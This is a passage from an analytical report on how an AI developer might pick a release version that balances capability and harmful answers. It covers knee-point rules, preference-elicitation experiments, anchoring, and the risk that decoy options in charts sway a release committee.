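Measuring harm on a logarithmic scale changes which version the rule picks. If the developer replaces each harm figure with its logarithm, as people often do when rates vary a great deal, going from 1 harmful answer to 2 counts as much as going from 25 to 50. The implicit exchange rate becomes 5.3 points of capability for each halving of harm. Moving from A to B gains 8.8 points per doubling of harm, which is above that rate, but moving from B to C gains only 4.9, so the rule picks B. The plain count is the better scale if every harmful answer carries about the same chance of real damage.

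### Angles and marginal utility

Branke, Deb and colleagues (2004), in *Finding Knees in Multi-objective Optimization*, proposed two other definitions. One picks the version where the frontier turns most sharply. The turn at each version is the change in direction between the line from one neighbour and the line to the other. On the rescaled axes, the frontier turns by 19° at B, 27° at C and 30° at D, so this rule picks D.

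The angle depends heavily on which neighbours exist. Suppose the developer adds a version with 78 points and 25 harmful answers, close to D. The frontier's bend is now split between D and the new version, so the angle at D falls to 21° and the rule switches to C. Das's rule still picks C, because the ends of the frontier haven't moved.

The other definition uses marginal utility, meaning how much a chooser would lose if a version disappeared. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, each version gets the score

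λ × rescaled capability − (1 − λ) × rescaled harm

For each λ, the rule gives the highest-scoring version its margin over the runner-up and gives every other version zero. It then averages these values over the whole range of λ and picks the version with the highest average. Of the five versions, D has the highest average at 0.013, compared with 0.006 for C and 0.005 for B. Paparella and colleagues describe a simpler form that counts how often each version scores highest. This also picks D, which scores highest for 31% of the weights, compared with 25% for C.

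Averaging over many weights still requires a choice about how to spread them, though it seems fairer than relying on a single exchange rate because it gives many possible choosers a say. Spreading λ evenly from 0 to 1 gives the imagined choosers a median exchange rate of 0.61, the same hidden rate as in Das's rule. This rate also changes in the same way when someone adds or removes an extreme version. The imagined choosers have no connection with the people the release would affect.

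### Trade-off utility and Kneedle

Li and colleagues call a version a knee if it has a net gain over every neighbouring version. To compare two versions, they rescale each measure by its range, then add up what one version gains relative to the other and subtract what it loses. Moving from C to D gains 0.20 of the capability range but loses 0.24 of the safety range, so C is better. C is the only knee among the five versions.

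The sum is the same quantity that Das's rule maximises, so the hidden exchange rate is the same too. But Li and colleagues compare each version only with those nearby, so a frontier with several bends can have several knees. They tested their method against five other methods on 134 artificial problems. It did about as well as the others when there was one knee and better when there were many. They intend the knees as a shortlist from which a person makes the final choice, but the shortlist can leave out the version that person would have wanted.

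In *Finding a “Kneedle” in a Haystack*, Satopa, Albrecht and colleagues describe an algorithm for detecting knees in the behaviour of computer systems. Kneedle works in four steps:

1. It fits a smooth curve to the measurements.
2. It rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1.
3. It subtracts one rescaled value from the other at each point, which gives the height of the curve above the diagonal.
4. It reports a peak in that height as a knee if the height then falls far enough.

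The height in the third step is Das's distance multiplied by √2, so Kneedle has the same hidden exchange rate. The last step also requires a decision about how large a decline is enough. According to kneed's *API Reference*, the guide to a software version of Kneedle, the user controls this with a sensitivity setting whose default is 1. At higher settings, the program reports a knee only after a clearer decline. The user also has to specify which way the curve bends. These settings help the program ignore small bumps in noisy data, but neither reflects how much harm matters.

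### Closeness to an ideal point

Another family of rules picks the version closest to an ideal one, which would be as capable as the most capable version and as safe as the safest. In the example, the ideal version would have 80 points and 1 harmful answer, but it doesn't exist. *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Characterization of Bulge Knees* (2015) notes that the point where a frontier bulges most is also close to the ideal point, which helps explain why these rules often agree with Das's.

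"Closest" can mean several things. One method adds up the shortfalls on the rescaled measures, a total called the Manhattan distance. Chiu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each measure's weight is 1 divided by its range. With two measures, it always gives the same answer as Das's rule. These weights take the place of preferences that someone would otherwise have to supply, though Chiu and colleagues present the method as needing no preferences.

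The straight-line distance squares the shortfalls before adding them, so it penalises a version that is very weak on one measure. A third method uses only the larger shortfall. The table applies these rules and the earlier ones to the same versions. For the two rules by Branke and colleagues, the ends of the frontier are also eligible.

| Rule | A to E | With F | Without E | A to E, logarithmic harm |
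|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line, or Manhattan distance to the ideal | C | D | B | B |
| Sharpest angle | D | D | B | A |
| Marginal utility | D | E | D | A |
| Straight-line distance to the ideal | C | D | C | B |
| Smallest worst shortfall | C | D | C | C |

The rules pick more than one version in every column, and no rule picks the same version across all columns. Together, they pick each of the five original versions at least once. A developer free to choose the rule, the set of versions and the scale could defend almost any release as the mathematically balanced one.

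Paparella and colleagues also describe a rule based on hypervolume, which with two measures is the area of a rectangle. The rectangle's opposite corners are the version's results and a reference point that represents a poor result. The rule picks the version with the largest rectangle. If the reference point is 50 capability points and 50 harmful answers, the rule picks C, with an area of 21 × 42 = 882, over D, with 27 × 30 = 810. If the reference point is 50 capability points and 100 harmful answers, it picks D, with 2,160, over C, with 1,932. The choice between C and D therefore depends on what result someone set as the worst worth considering.

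Paparella and colleagues' own rule, Population Distance from Utopia, gives each user or search query its own ideal point, then adds up the squares of the system's shortfalls from those points. In their experiments, changing the individual ideals could lead to a very different choice. A developer of AI models could use the same idea to set a stricter ideal for biology questions than for cooking questions, a difference that an average over all requests would hide. Because the designer can choose the ideals, the rule is better understood as a way to apply preferences in detail than as a way to avoid them.

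### When a knee can settle an argument

The best argument for choosing a knee is that a sharp one suits people with very different values. The improved version from the earlier example, with 75 points and 3 harmful answers, is best for exchange rates from about 0.12 to 12.5, a roughly hundredfold range. Das's rule picks it with or without F, with or without E, and on either scale for harm.

In general, the band for a version at a bend runs from the gain per extra harmful answer just after the bend to the gain just before it. Everyone whose rate lies inside the band can agree on that version. Someone who expects a harmful answer to lead to a catastrophe may have a rate of 50, and would still want A. Choosing the knee leaves only people with unusually high or low rates in disagreement, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

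The original five versions have no knee like this. C is best for exchange rates from 0.5 to 1.4, so the top of its band is less than three times the bottom, compared with five times for B and D. Das's rule picks C even though, by this measure, C suits the narrowest range of choosers of the three. A developer who uses a knee to defend a release should therefore report both its position and the band of exchange rates for which it is best.

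On a smooth frontier, every change in the exchange rate between capability and safety moves the best point a little, so no point is best over a wide range of exchange rates. Suppose the rescaled frontier is a quarter circle, so that capability² + safety² = 1. Das's rule picks the middle, with 0.71 on each measure. Someone who values a unit of safety twice as much as a unit of capability would choose 0.45 for capability and 0.89 for safety. Picking the middle therefore means siding with people who weight the two rescaled measures equally.

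Chiu and colleagues show that if the frontier is straight, as Plaut found for small agents, all the points on it tie. Real measurements contain some error, so in practice the rule would pick whichever version the errors happened to favour. If the frontier bends inwards, the safest version and the most capable one tie for first place, and the rule cannot choose between them.

### How recent AI papers pick their point

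AI researchers rarely use a formal knee rule to balance capability and safety. One common method is to try several values of a penalty and choose one as the default. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, did this for a system that decides which tools an AI agent can see at each step. The system looks for the plan with the lowest value of

number of steps + λ × total risk

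Reading a file has a risk of 0, a reversible change has a risk of 1, and an irreversible action such as sending money has a risk of 4. The researchers tried six values of λ from 0 to 4 and made 2 the default. At that value, one irreversible action counts as much as eight extra steps.

Their tests showed little trade-off between safety and task completion. The system never showed the agent a dangerous tool without authorisation at any value of λ. The simulated agent completed 89% of the 182 tasks when λ was 0.5 or lower, and all of them when it was 1 or higher. Low penalties hurt performance because the system planned a risky shortcut, which a separate permission check then blocked. Values of 1, 2 and 4 did equally well, and the default of 2 is sensible for this benchmark because it is well above the values that caused the problem. But the experiment doesn't show how long a detour is worth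 taking to avoid an irreversible action. Iyer and Suresh Babu describe λ as an "operator-chosen risk appetite" and suggest that a personal assistant might need a lower value than an agent that handles a company's finances.

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) object to weighted sums like this one. They worked on harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent, including its instructions, tools and checks. They measured how often their agents' code worked and how often it resisted attack. A weighted sum can never select a point from a part of the frontier that bends inwards. Elsewhere, a large enough gain in working code will always outweigh a loss of security. While searching for better harnesses, Yu and colleagues instead kept several, each suited to a different balance of the two goals. Their system outperformed a version that used a weighted sum, though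 they attribute the difference to several techniques, not only to how the goals were combined. In their tests, better harnesses often improved both measures.

Yu and colleagues chose the "most balanced" harness to deploy, meaning the one whose lower score was highest. This is the smallest-worst-shortfall rule, with the ideal fixed at 100% on both measures. Because the ideal is fixed in advance, adding a reckless version can't shift the scale. But the rule treats a percentage point on one test as equal to a percentage point on the other, so its choice depends heavily on how hard each test is. Suppose the capability scores in the five-version example are percentages. Version E scores 80% for capability and 95% for safety, because it gives 50 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. Capability is the lower score for every version, so the rule picks the most capable one, E. A harder safety test could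 lead the rule to pick a different version, even if the models stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues also report how often a single attempt produced code that was both working and secure. This measure avoids a trade-off between two averages by counting insecure code as a failure, like code that doesn't run. That is reasonable for a programmer who would throw away either one. It suits a public release less well, because a useless answer wastes one person's time, while a harmful answer can injure someone else.

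Other researchers map the frontier and let practitioners choose the balance they want. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, combined the weights of models that specialised in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Their method uses earlier results to predict which combination is most worth testing next. It found better frontiers than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons on new questions.

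Even here, the researchers had to make choices about what counts as a good frontier. They scored each frontier by hypervolume, using reference points they set themselves. For one pair of models, the reference point was 32% for following instructions and 64% for mathematics, so a combination that scored below 64% in mathematics would add nothing to the frontier's score, however well it followed instructions.

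## Experiments on drawing out a decision maker's preferences

The formulas for picking a knee depend on hidden assumptions about how much harm matters, so a developer may prefer to ask people directly. But few people could say with confidence how many benchmark points one harmful answer is worth. Elicitation procedures draw out preferences through easier questions or trial choices. Many alternate between showing the chooser new options and collecting their reactions. In experiments, people often settle on an option within minutes, but their choice can depend on the starting point and on how the questions are asked.

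### Targets and limits

In the reference-point method, the chooser names a target for each measure. A program finds the available version closest to those targets, and the chooser accepts it or changes the targets and tries again. Ceyhan (2026) writes in *ParetoChat* that people often find targets easier to interpret than abstract weights.

The program needs a definition of "closest". Huber, Geiger and Sevaux (2014), in *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem*, used the method to plan deliveries. They divided the shortfall on each measure by the range of outcomes on that measure, then looked for the plan whose larger shortfall was smallest. In the example with five versions, the ranges are 30 capability points and 49 harmful answers per 1,000 hazardous requests, so

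capability shortfall = (target − capability) ÷ 30

harm shortfall = (harm − target) ÷ 49

If a version beats the target on a measure, its shortfall on that measure is negative. The table gives the larger of the two shortfalls for each of two targets.

| Version | Capability, harm | Target of 75 points and 5 harmful answers | Target of 70 points and 2 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
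| B | 64, 3 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| C | 71, 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| D | 77, 20 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| E | 80, 50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The program returns C for both targets. That seems reasonable for the first, but a chooser who asked for 2 harmful answers may be surprised to get 8. C misses the harm target by 6 answers, and B misses the capability target by 6 points. The harm range is wider, so C's miss counts as smaller in the formula.

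To get B by changing the targets, the chooser has to ask for less capability, for example with a target of 67 points and 2 harmful answers. Someone who didn't know the formula would have little reason to try that. Asking for even less harm is the more obvious change, but it fails because C's shortfall is 0.16 even with a harm target of zero, still below B's 0.20. Leaving version E out of the comparison would also produce B, as it did with Das's rule.

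If the chooser sets a hard limit instead, the program discards every version that exceeds it. A harm limit of 5 rules out C, D and E, and B is the closest remaining version to either target. A limit of 2 leaves only A, whereas a target of 2 leads to C. When a committee member says "no more than 2 harmful answers", someone therefore needs to ask whether any gain in capability would justify a third.

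Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, ask the decision maker for both a preferred value and a strict limit. In one of their examples, internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, a clinician might want the radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumour but refuse any plan that covers less than 90%. The clinician might also prefer a bladder dose below 513 centigrays and rule out anything above 601. After seeing a few plans, the clinician changes one of these numbers, and the program suggests more plans.

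The program also searches just beyond the limits for plans that are much better on some measure. In the five-version example, a committee with a limit of 5 harmful answers would get B, and the program could show that a limit of 8 would add 7 points of capability. The committee might keep its limit, but it would know how much capability it was giving up.

### Weights and comparisons

Swing weighting obtains an exchange rate by asking about whole ranges. The chooser imagines a version that is as bad as possible on both measures, with 50 capability points and 50 harmful answers. They say which they would improve first: capability, up to 80 points, or harm, down to 1 answer. The preferred improvement scores 100, and the chooser rates the other in comparison. If they pick harm and give capability 60, then

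w = (30 ÷ 49) × (100 ÷ 60) ≈ 1.02

At this exchange rate, C is the best version. If the chooser rates capability at 40 instead, w is 1.53 and B is best. If the chooser rates the two improvements equally, w is 0.61, which is the rate implicit in Das's rule. Using that rule therefore amounts to assuming that everyone would rate them equally.

The ratings apply only to the ranges the chooser had in mind. Suppose the developer adds version F, with 81 points and 200 harmful answers. An analyst who reused the old ratings would get a w of 0.26 and recommend D, although the chooser's views hadn't changed. The analyst should ask for new ratings, since cutting harmful answers from 200 to 1 is a much bigger improvement than cutting them from 50 to 1.

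With paired comparisons, the chooser doesn't have to state any numbers. A chooser who prefers B to C has a w above 1.4, and one who also prefers B to A has a w below 7. If the chooser has a single, steady exchange rate, three well-chosen comparisons are always enough to find the best of the five versions.

Real answers are less tidy. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, assume that people compare options by their true value plus some random noise:

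the chooser picks X over Y when value of X + noise > value of Y + noise

Suppose a chooser's w is 1.5, so B scores 59.5 and C scores 59. If the noise for each version has a standard deviation of 2 points, the chooser will pick C about 43% of the time. The analyst therefore learns very little from one comparison between such close versions. The mistake is also minor, since C is only half a point worse by the chooser's own standard.

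Zintgraf and colleagues use a program that fits a flexible curve to people's answers rather than assuming a single exchange rate. The program then selects the next option by how much it might improve on the best one so far. The researchers also asked people to rank all the options they had seen, which gives the program more information from the same number of options.

### Trials with people

Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants looked for the best job offer based on salary, days working from home and length of probation. In the one minute allowed for each method, they answered about 15 paired comparisons or 8 to 10 ranking questions. They found similarly good jobs with each method. Participants most often felt that the program understood them when they compared pairs, but ranking was most often their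 first choice for a real decision.

Each participant had a written description of an imaginary person and tried to choose as that person would, rather than by their own preferences. This let the researchers score the results, but it also means the experiment tested how well people can communicate preferences they already have.

A second trial used real preferences. Amsterdam wanted to improve traffic control in one of its busiest areas. The researchers simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic under 256 settings and measured 11 kinds of delay and queue. After they removed the dominated settings, 75 remained. Two of the city's traffic experts searched these for the best one, using both paired comparisons and ranking.

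| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Paired comparisons | Ranking |
| Questions answered, paired comparisons | 22 | 20 |
| Questions answered, ranking | 8 | 12 |
| Time, paired comparisons | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time, ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking, and both spent longer on whichever method came first. They chose the same setting when ranking but different settings when comparing pairs, so at least one of them changed their choice when the method changed. This shows that an experienced official can give different answers to the same problem within minutes, though two people are too few to show that ranking produces agreement.

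Chen and colleagues tested their combination of targets and limits on 21 Mechanical Turk workers, who selected AI-generated magazine covers to match a stated balance of realism and vivid colour. After two rounds, the workers found better covers with this method than with paired comparisons or full rankings, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05 for both). They trusted the method more but found it harder, rating its mental effort at 3.75 out of 5, against 2.25 to 3 for the other methods.

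The same researchers asked one expert to plan radiotherapy for three past patients, balancing six objectives within 30 minutes. On a scale where doctor-approved plans score 1, the expert's plans averaged 1.11 with targets and limits and about 0.8 with the other methods. The difference is large but comes from one person. It may also depend on the expert already knowing which doses are dangerous, whereas experts on AI misuse have far less evidence about how many harmful answers are too many.

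### Where the search starts

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or option one sees. In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) tested for anchoring in two interactive methods, using a problem with three objectives. In the Zionts–Wallenius method, people make comparisons, beginning from a fixed solution, and the program infers weights from their answers. In free search, people explore the options as they like. The starting point influenced people's final choices in the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect in free search. Buchanan and Corner suggested that a method's structure affects how strongly it anchors people.

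Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, measured the effect of an analyst's first suggestion. Their 320 participants imagined renting a flat for between €700 and €1,500 a month. They named the rent halfway in value, so that a fall from €1,500 to that rent would be as welcome as a further fall to €700. Before answering, one group considered suggestions of €860 and €1,020, and another considered €1,340 and €1,180.

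The average answer was 42% of the way up the range after low suggestions and 49% after high ones, or about €1,040 and €1,090 on the full range. The researchers also asked about commuting distance, where the averages were 40% and 45%.

A release committee could answer the same question to show whether the fiftieth harmful answer matters as much to it as the first. The committee would name the number of harmful answers halfway in value between 50 and 1. If that number moved as much as the rents did, the estimated weight of each harmful answer in the lower half of the range would change by about 17%, assuming that value changes at a steady rate on each side of the midpoint. C is best over an almost threefold range of exchange rates, so a 17% shift would change the choice only for someone already close to preferring B or D. On a smooth frontier with many versions, it would usually change the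 choice.

A more worrying result concerns a third flat, which participants had earlier adjusted until they liked it exactly as much as two others. It should therefore have scored 0.5, but it averaged 0.52 in the group that saw low suggestions and 0.59 in the group that saw high ones. In the second group, the calculated score was above 0.5 for 82% of participants, which ranked the third flat above two others they had said they liked just as much.

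The first suggestion can shift all of a person's answers in the same direction, so the usual consistency check, which only compares those answers with each other, is unlikely to catch the shift. Making no suggestion, or making one low and one high suggestion, helped with rents, and the average answers were then between 43% and 46%. The results for commuting were less clear. The questions were also hard, and the researchers excluded 84 of the 404 people who finished for giving impossible values or the same value three times.

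### Changing one's mind

Decision makers also contradict themselves. In *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990) had management students solve two realistic problems by searching freely on a computer. They found persistent intransitive choices, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No fixed scoring of the options, including one based on an exchange rate, can produce such a cycle.

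In *Behavioral Issues in MCDM* (1997), Korhonen and Wallenius drew on experiments and their practical experience. Ceyhan reports their findings that people return to options they had rejected, make mistakes, and gradually learn what they want. People often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied, tired, or more sensitive to losses than to gains.

If choosers are sensitive to losses, the version they start from could determine their choice. Suppose a chooser with a w of 1.2, who should prefer C to B, counts every loss double. Moving from B to C gains 7 capability points, but the 5 extra harmful answers feel like a loss of 12 points, so they stay at B. If they start at C, moving to B gains the equivalent of 6 points but feels like a loss of 14, so they stay at C. A method called NAUTILUS avoids much of this effect by starting from a deliberately poor option and improving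 it step by step, so the chooser doesn't have to give anything up.

People sometimes change their minds for sensible reasons, such as learning what is achievable. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) tests programs that detect such changes and discard outdated answers. The decision makers were simulated, so the researchers knew when a preference had really changed. With a real committee, an analyst would have to guess whether a new answer came from learning, fatigue or pressure from a colleague.

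Shavarani and colleagues also point out that a decision maker who cares about something the program ignores may prefer an option that looks dominated. If a committee member keeps choosing such a version, the developer should ask what the tests are missing before treating the choice as an error.

### Readable preferences and plain language

Many programs that learn a decision maker's preferences can't show what they have learned in a form that person can read. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* that important decisions in fields such as healthcare and defence need more transparency, partly so that people can be held accountable. Their program turns paired comparisons into a decision tree, a set of branching rules that people can inspect.

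To build the tree, the program looks for a dividing line that separates preferred options from rejected ones. Suppose a committee member makes four comparisons. In three of them, the preferred version gives fewer than 10 harmful answers and the rejected one gives more. In the fourth, both versions give fewer than 10. A dividing line at 10 separates three of the four pairs, so it scores 0.75. The program uses the line with the highest score, then repeats the process with the remaining comparisons on each side. A finished tree might show that the committee member first wants fewer than 10 harmful answers, and after that cares mainly about capability.

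In tests on artificial problems, this program was better than two alternatives at finding the most preferred option, although the average quality of its final set of options was slightly worse. A readable tree would let committee members object if it misrepresented their views, and let outsiders see which measures led to a decision.

ParetoChat lets people state their preferences in ordinary language. Ceyhan, who works at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com, built it around a large language model that translates a request into weights, targets or an order of priority. A conventional program then finds a matching solution, and the user responds to it in words.

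Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with another AI agent acting as the decision maker. On problems with three objectives and a simple weighted score, the agent looked at about 6 solutions with ParetoChat and 18 with the reference-point method. But ParetoChat found the best available solution in only 1 of 30 runs, compared with 7 for the reference-point method. When Ceyhan told the agent to continue for at least 15 rounds, ParetoChat found the best solution in 9 runs.

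In a trial on past courier assignments, a user asked ParetoChat to minimise delivery delays and then asked twice how low they could go. The program gave delay a weight of 0.8 or 0.9 but kept some weight on the other objectives. It put delay strictly first only when the user named the technical method for doing so. Ceyhan warns that translating users' requests "introduces a new interpretation risk" and recommends showing users how the program has interpreted their requests.

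The same risk would arise if a committee told such a program to "put safety first", because the program could defensibly interpret those words in several ways. If it gave strict priority to low harm, it would choose A. If it divided each measure by its range and then gave harm a weight of 0.8 and capability a weight of 0.2, it would choose B. If it maximised capability within a limit of 10 harmful answers, it would choose C.

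### Whether the preferences were there beforehand

One explanation for these results is that people have real preferences but the procedures measure them badly. The noise in Zintgraf and colleagues' model reflects this view. If this is right, an analyst can measure the preferences more accurately by asking more questions, avoiding suggestions and averaging out mistakes.

Sun and colleagues take the other view, that people form preferences partly while answering. If so, there may be no true halfway rent for the procedure to discover, and two careful procedures could produce different answers without either being wrong. Whoever runs the procedure would influence the result, even if they were trying to be neutral.

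Anchoring fits both explanations. The persistent circles in the students' choices count against the idea that people simply have fixed preferences and make random errors, because random errors shouldn't form lasting patterns. The studies with assigned goals, such as the job offers and the magazine covers, can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers supplied the preferences.

Whether people already have a firm preference probably depends on the question. Almost anyone would reject the reckless version F, and someone who expects a single harmful answer to cause a catastrophe will also have a firm view. But most people have never had to trade benchmark points against harmful answers. Even on rent, which people have experience of paying, Sun and colleagues could shift their answers with two suggestions. Many members of a release committee would probably work out their exchange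 rates during the meeting.

### Using these methods in a release committee

With only five versions, a committee doesn't need a program to search for options. Each member could rank all five before hearing anyone else's view, much as the Amsterdam experts ranked traffic settings. Half the members could look at the safest version first, and the other half at the most capable. If the two halves reached different conclusions, the starting point might have affected the result, and the committee could repeat the exercise with a different method, such as swing weighting.

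Members should also say whether each number they give is a target or a limit, and see what relaxing each limit would gain. It would help to ask separately how likely a harmful answer is to lead to an attack and how bad an attack would be. Security specialists may be much better placed to answer the first question than the second.

Researchers have not tested whether drawing out preferences in this way would work for AI releases. The people in these experiments chose flats, jobs, magazine covers, traffic settings and treatment plans. Most of these choices involved outcomes the chooser could picture, and the options came with definite scores. A release committee must work with noisy test results and a small chance of catastrophe. Its members may also have a financial interest in releasing the more capable version, and most of the people who could be harmed are not on the committee.

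Participants in the experiments also chose alone. ParetoChat cannot handle group decisions, as Ceyhan acknowledges, and combining several people's preferences raises further problems. Anchoring might be weaker in a group if members start from different points, or stronger if everyone follows the first speaker.

If the developer's staff run the procedure, they choose which version to show first, what ranges to use, how to word the questions and when to stop. They can also influence the result by how they present the options, for example by including decoys or splitting one criterion into several. The developer could make this influence easier to check by publishing the questions and the order in which members saw the versions. An outside group could then repeat the procedure from a different starting point.

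## Experiments on how the display of options changes the choice

Staff who prepare the options for a release committee can influence its choice without falsifying anything. In experiments that used only accurate data, people moved towards an option when researchers placed a slightly worse one beside it, added a more extreme one, or described one criterion in more detail than another. These effects are usually modest, and some disappear in many settings. They matter most when people have no firm view of how much of one criterion to trade for another, which is probably true of many committee members.

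### Decoys in tables and scatterplots

A decoy is a dominated option (one that is worse than another option in some respect and better in none) whose presence makes the option that dominates it more popular. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2017) gives the example of an election. Bob has a good education plan and Alice has a good plan for controlling crime. A third candidate, Eve, resembles Alice but has a weaker plan on crime. Voters who care only about these two issues have no reason to choose Eve, yet her presence tends to draw voters to Alice. Eve is the decoy, Alice is the target and Bob is the competitor. Marketing researchers documented this pattern in 1982 and called it the attraction effect.

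The effect violates a principle of rational choice called regularity, which holds that adding an option should never increase the share of people who choose an existing one:

share choosing X from {X, Y, Z} ≤ share choosing X from {X, Y}

One explanation is that the decoy gives people an easy reason for their choice, since Alice is at least better than Eve. Another is that the decoy makes the target's strong point seem more important. Either way, people have to notice that the target dominates the decoy. Earlier research also found a stronger effect when people knew they would have to justify their choice, as a release committee usually must.

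Dimara and her colleagues tested whether decoys also work in charts. In their first experiment, 305 people recruited online chose between gyms rated for cleanliness and variety of equipment. One gym scored 5 for cleanliness and 2 for variety, and the other scored 2 and 5. Some participants also saw a decoy, a third gym that matched the higher score of one of these gyms but was one point below its lower score. Each participant saw the ratings in either a table or a scatterplot, with about 50 people in each of the six conditions.

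| Display | Change in the cleaner gym's share when it had a decoy | Change in the other gym's share when it had a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Table | −6 points | +20 points |
| Scatterplot | +18 points | +3 points |

Only the two large changes were clearly distinguishable from chance, and the researchers couldn't explain why the decoy worked for different gyms in the two displays. Adding the two changes in each row gives an overall shift of about 14 points for the table and 21 for the scatterplot. In a statistical comparison, a real effect was 150 times more likely than practically no effect for the scatterplot and 34 times more likely for the table.

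Their second experiment used a display closer to what a developer might show a committee. Participants chose between lottery tickets on a scatterplot of about 20 points, with the chance of winning on one axis and the prize on the other. Only two tickets on each plot were undominated, one with a better chance and the other with a bigger prize, and both were worth about $10 on average. The researchers placed 10 to 20 decoys near one of these two tickets, along with a few other dominated tickets. Each participant made 20 choices and received a small bonus for winning tickets. Each pair of undominated tickets appeared twice, with the decoys near a different ticket each time.

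The analysis covered 73 people. Setting aside the few pairs that included a dominated ticket, they chose as follows:

| Choices across the two versions of a plot | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The better chance both times | 59% |
| The bigger prize both times | 10% |
| Whichever ticket had the decoys nearby | 23% |
| Whichever ticket did not | 8% |

People chose the ticket with the better chance 82% of the time when the decoys were near it and 67% of the time when they were near the other ticket. The average shift was 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 22. Most choices stayed the same, but nearly three quarters of those that changed moved to the ticket near the decoys.

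The 15-point shift somewhat overstates the effect on a typical group. The researchers left out roughly 30 people who always chose the best chance of winning, because their preference was too strong for decoys to change. If each of them is counted as a shift of zero, the average falls to about 10 points. Dimara and colleagues ran another scatterplot experiment between these two, but its results were inconclusive.

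Few participants seemed to know what was happening. When asked whether the uneven spread of tickets had affected their choices, 41% answered "never" or "rarely". Hardly anyone could give a sensible reason why one area had more tickets.

### Failed replications and the replies

Other researchers have had much less success with decoys. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies with options that people could see, taste or recognise, such as fruit, hotel rooms and films. None of them found an attraction effect. In 14 of the 19, the target's share was lower with the decoy present, partly because some people chose the decoy itself. Adding a bottled water named Duck Fart to a choice between Volvic and another brand reduced Volvic's share from 70% to 52%, although Volvic was similar to the decoy and had a better name.

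Frederick and his co-authors suspected that the attraction effect depends on describing the options in numbers. They offered 507 people a safe bet and a risky one, with or without a decoy that was slightly worse than the risky bet. When the chance of winning appeared as a percentage, the decoy raised the risky bet's share from 14% to 28%. When the chance appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share barely changed, from 24% to 26%. A second study with 791 people gave the same pattern. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product and got only 11 reliable results.

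Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that these failures are unsurprising. A decoy has little influence when people care much more about something else, such as avoiding a flavour they dislike, or when they are unlikely to notice that one option dominates another. Simonson argued that well-designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is one of the attributes.

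The largest recent test, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), supports part of each position. The researchers fixed their methods and main analyses before collecting data from 2,293 people. About 2,000 of them chose among three versions of products such as laptops and paper towels, and the rest chose between two. The researchers varied the order of the options, the layout, and whether the ratings appeared as numbers or bar graphs. They found an attraction effect in 23 of the 24 combinations, and on average people chose the target 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with bar graphs, as Frederick and his co-authors would expect, but still present.

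The results also depended on the products. For two products from an earlier study that had found strong effects, 20 of the 24 combinations showed a clear effect. For three products with new ratings, only 11 did.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether decoys influence ordinary shopping. A release committee, unlike a shopper tasting drinks, compares versions by their scores in tables or charts. Researchers have most often found the decoy effect with this kind of display. But committee members may have strong views about safety, and strong prior preferences weaken the effect.

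The effect may also be small in practice. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) measured it in money and found that people preferred the target until it cost 8% more than the competitor. An effect of that size would sway people who were nearly indifferent, but not someone with a firm reason to prefer another option.

### A decoy for version C

The developer in the five-version example could add a sixth version to the chart, with 70 capability points and 9 harmful answers per 1,000 hazardous requests. C, with 71 points and 8 harmful answers, is better on both measures. None of the other four versions is, because A and B are less capable than the new version and D and E are less safe. The experiments suggest that plotting the new version would draw some committee members towards C, but nobody has tested decoys on people choosing between AI models.

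The committee has no reason to change its mind because of the new version. C is still best for the same exchange rates, and Das's rule still picks it, because adding a version moves this kind of computed knee only if that version is an extreme. A developer who preferred E could instead plot a version with 79 points and 55 harmful answers, which only E dominates.

Hasan and colleagues found that the decoy had the weakest effect when the competitor stood between it and the target. In a table sorted by capability, the new version would be right next to C, so an ordinary, sensible layout would put the decoy where it is likely to work best.

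But C is also in the middle of the frontier, which may protect the committee. *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces* reports two experiments with larger sets of options. The effect remained significant with up to five options, and two decoys near the same target worked better than one, although adding more could weaken the effect. Decoys did not draw people to an intermediate option when the set included compromise options. If that result also holds for the committee, a decoy may be better at drawing members to A or E than to C.

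The committee might also doubt that C dominates the new version, since a difference of one harmful answer in 1,000 requests could easily be due to chance. A chart that showed this uncertainty would make the dominance less obvious and might make the decoy less effective.

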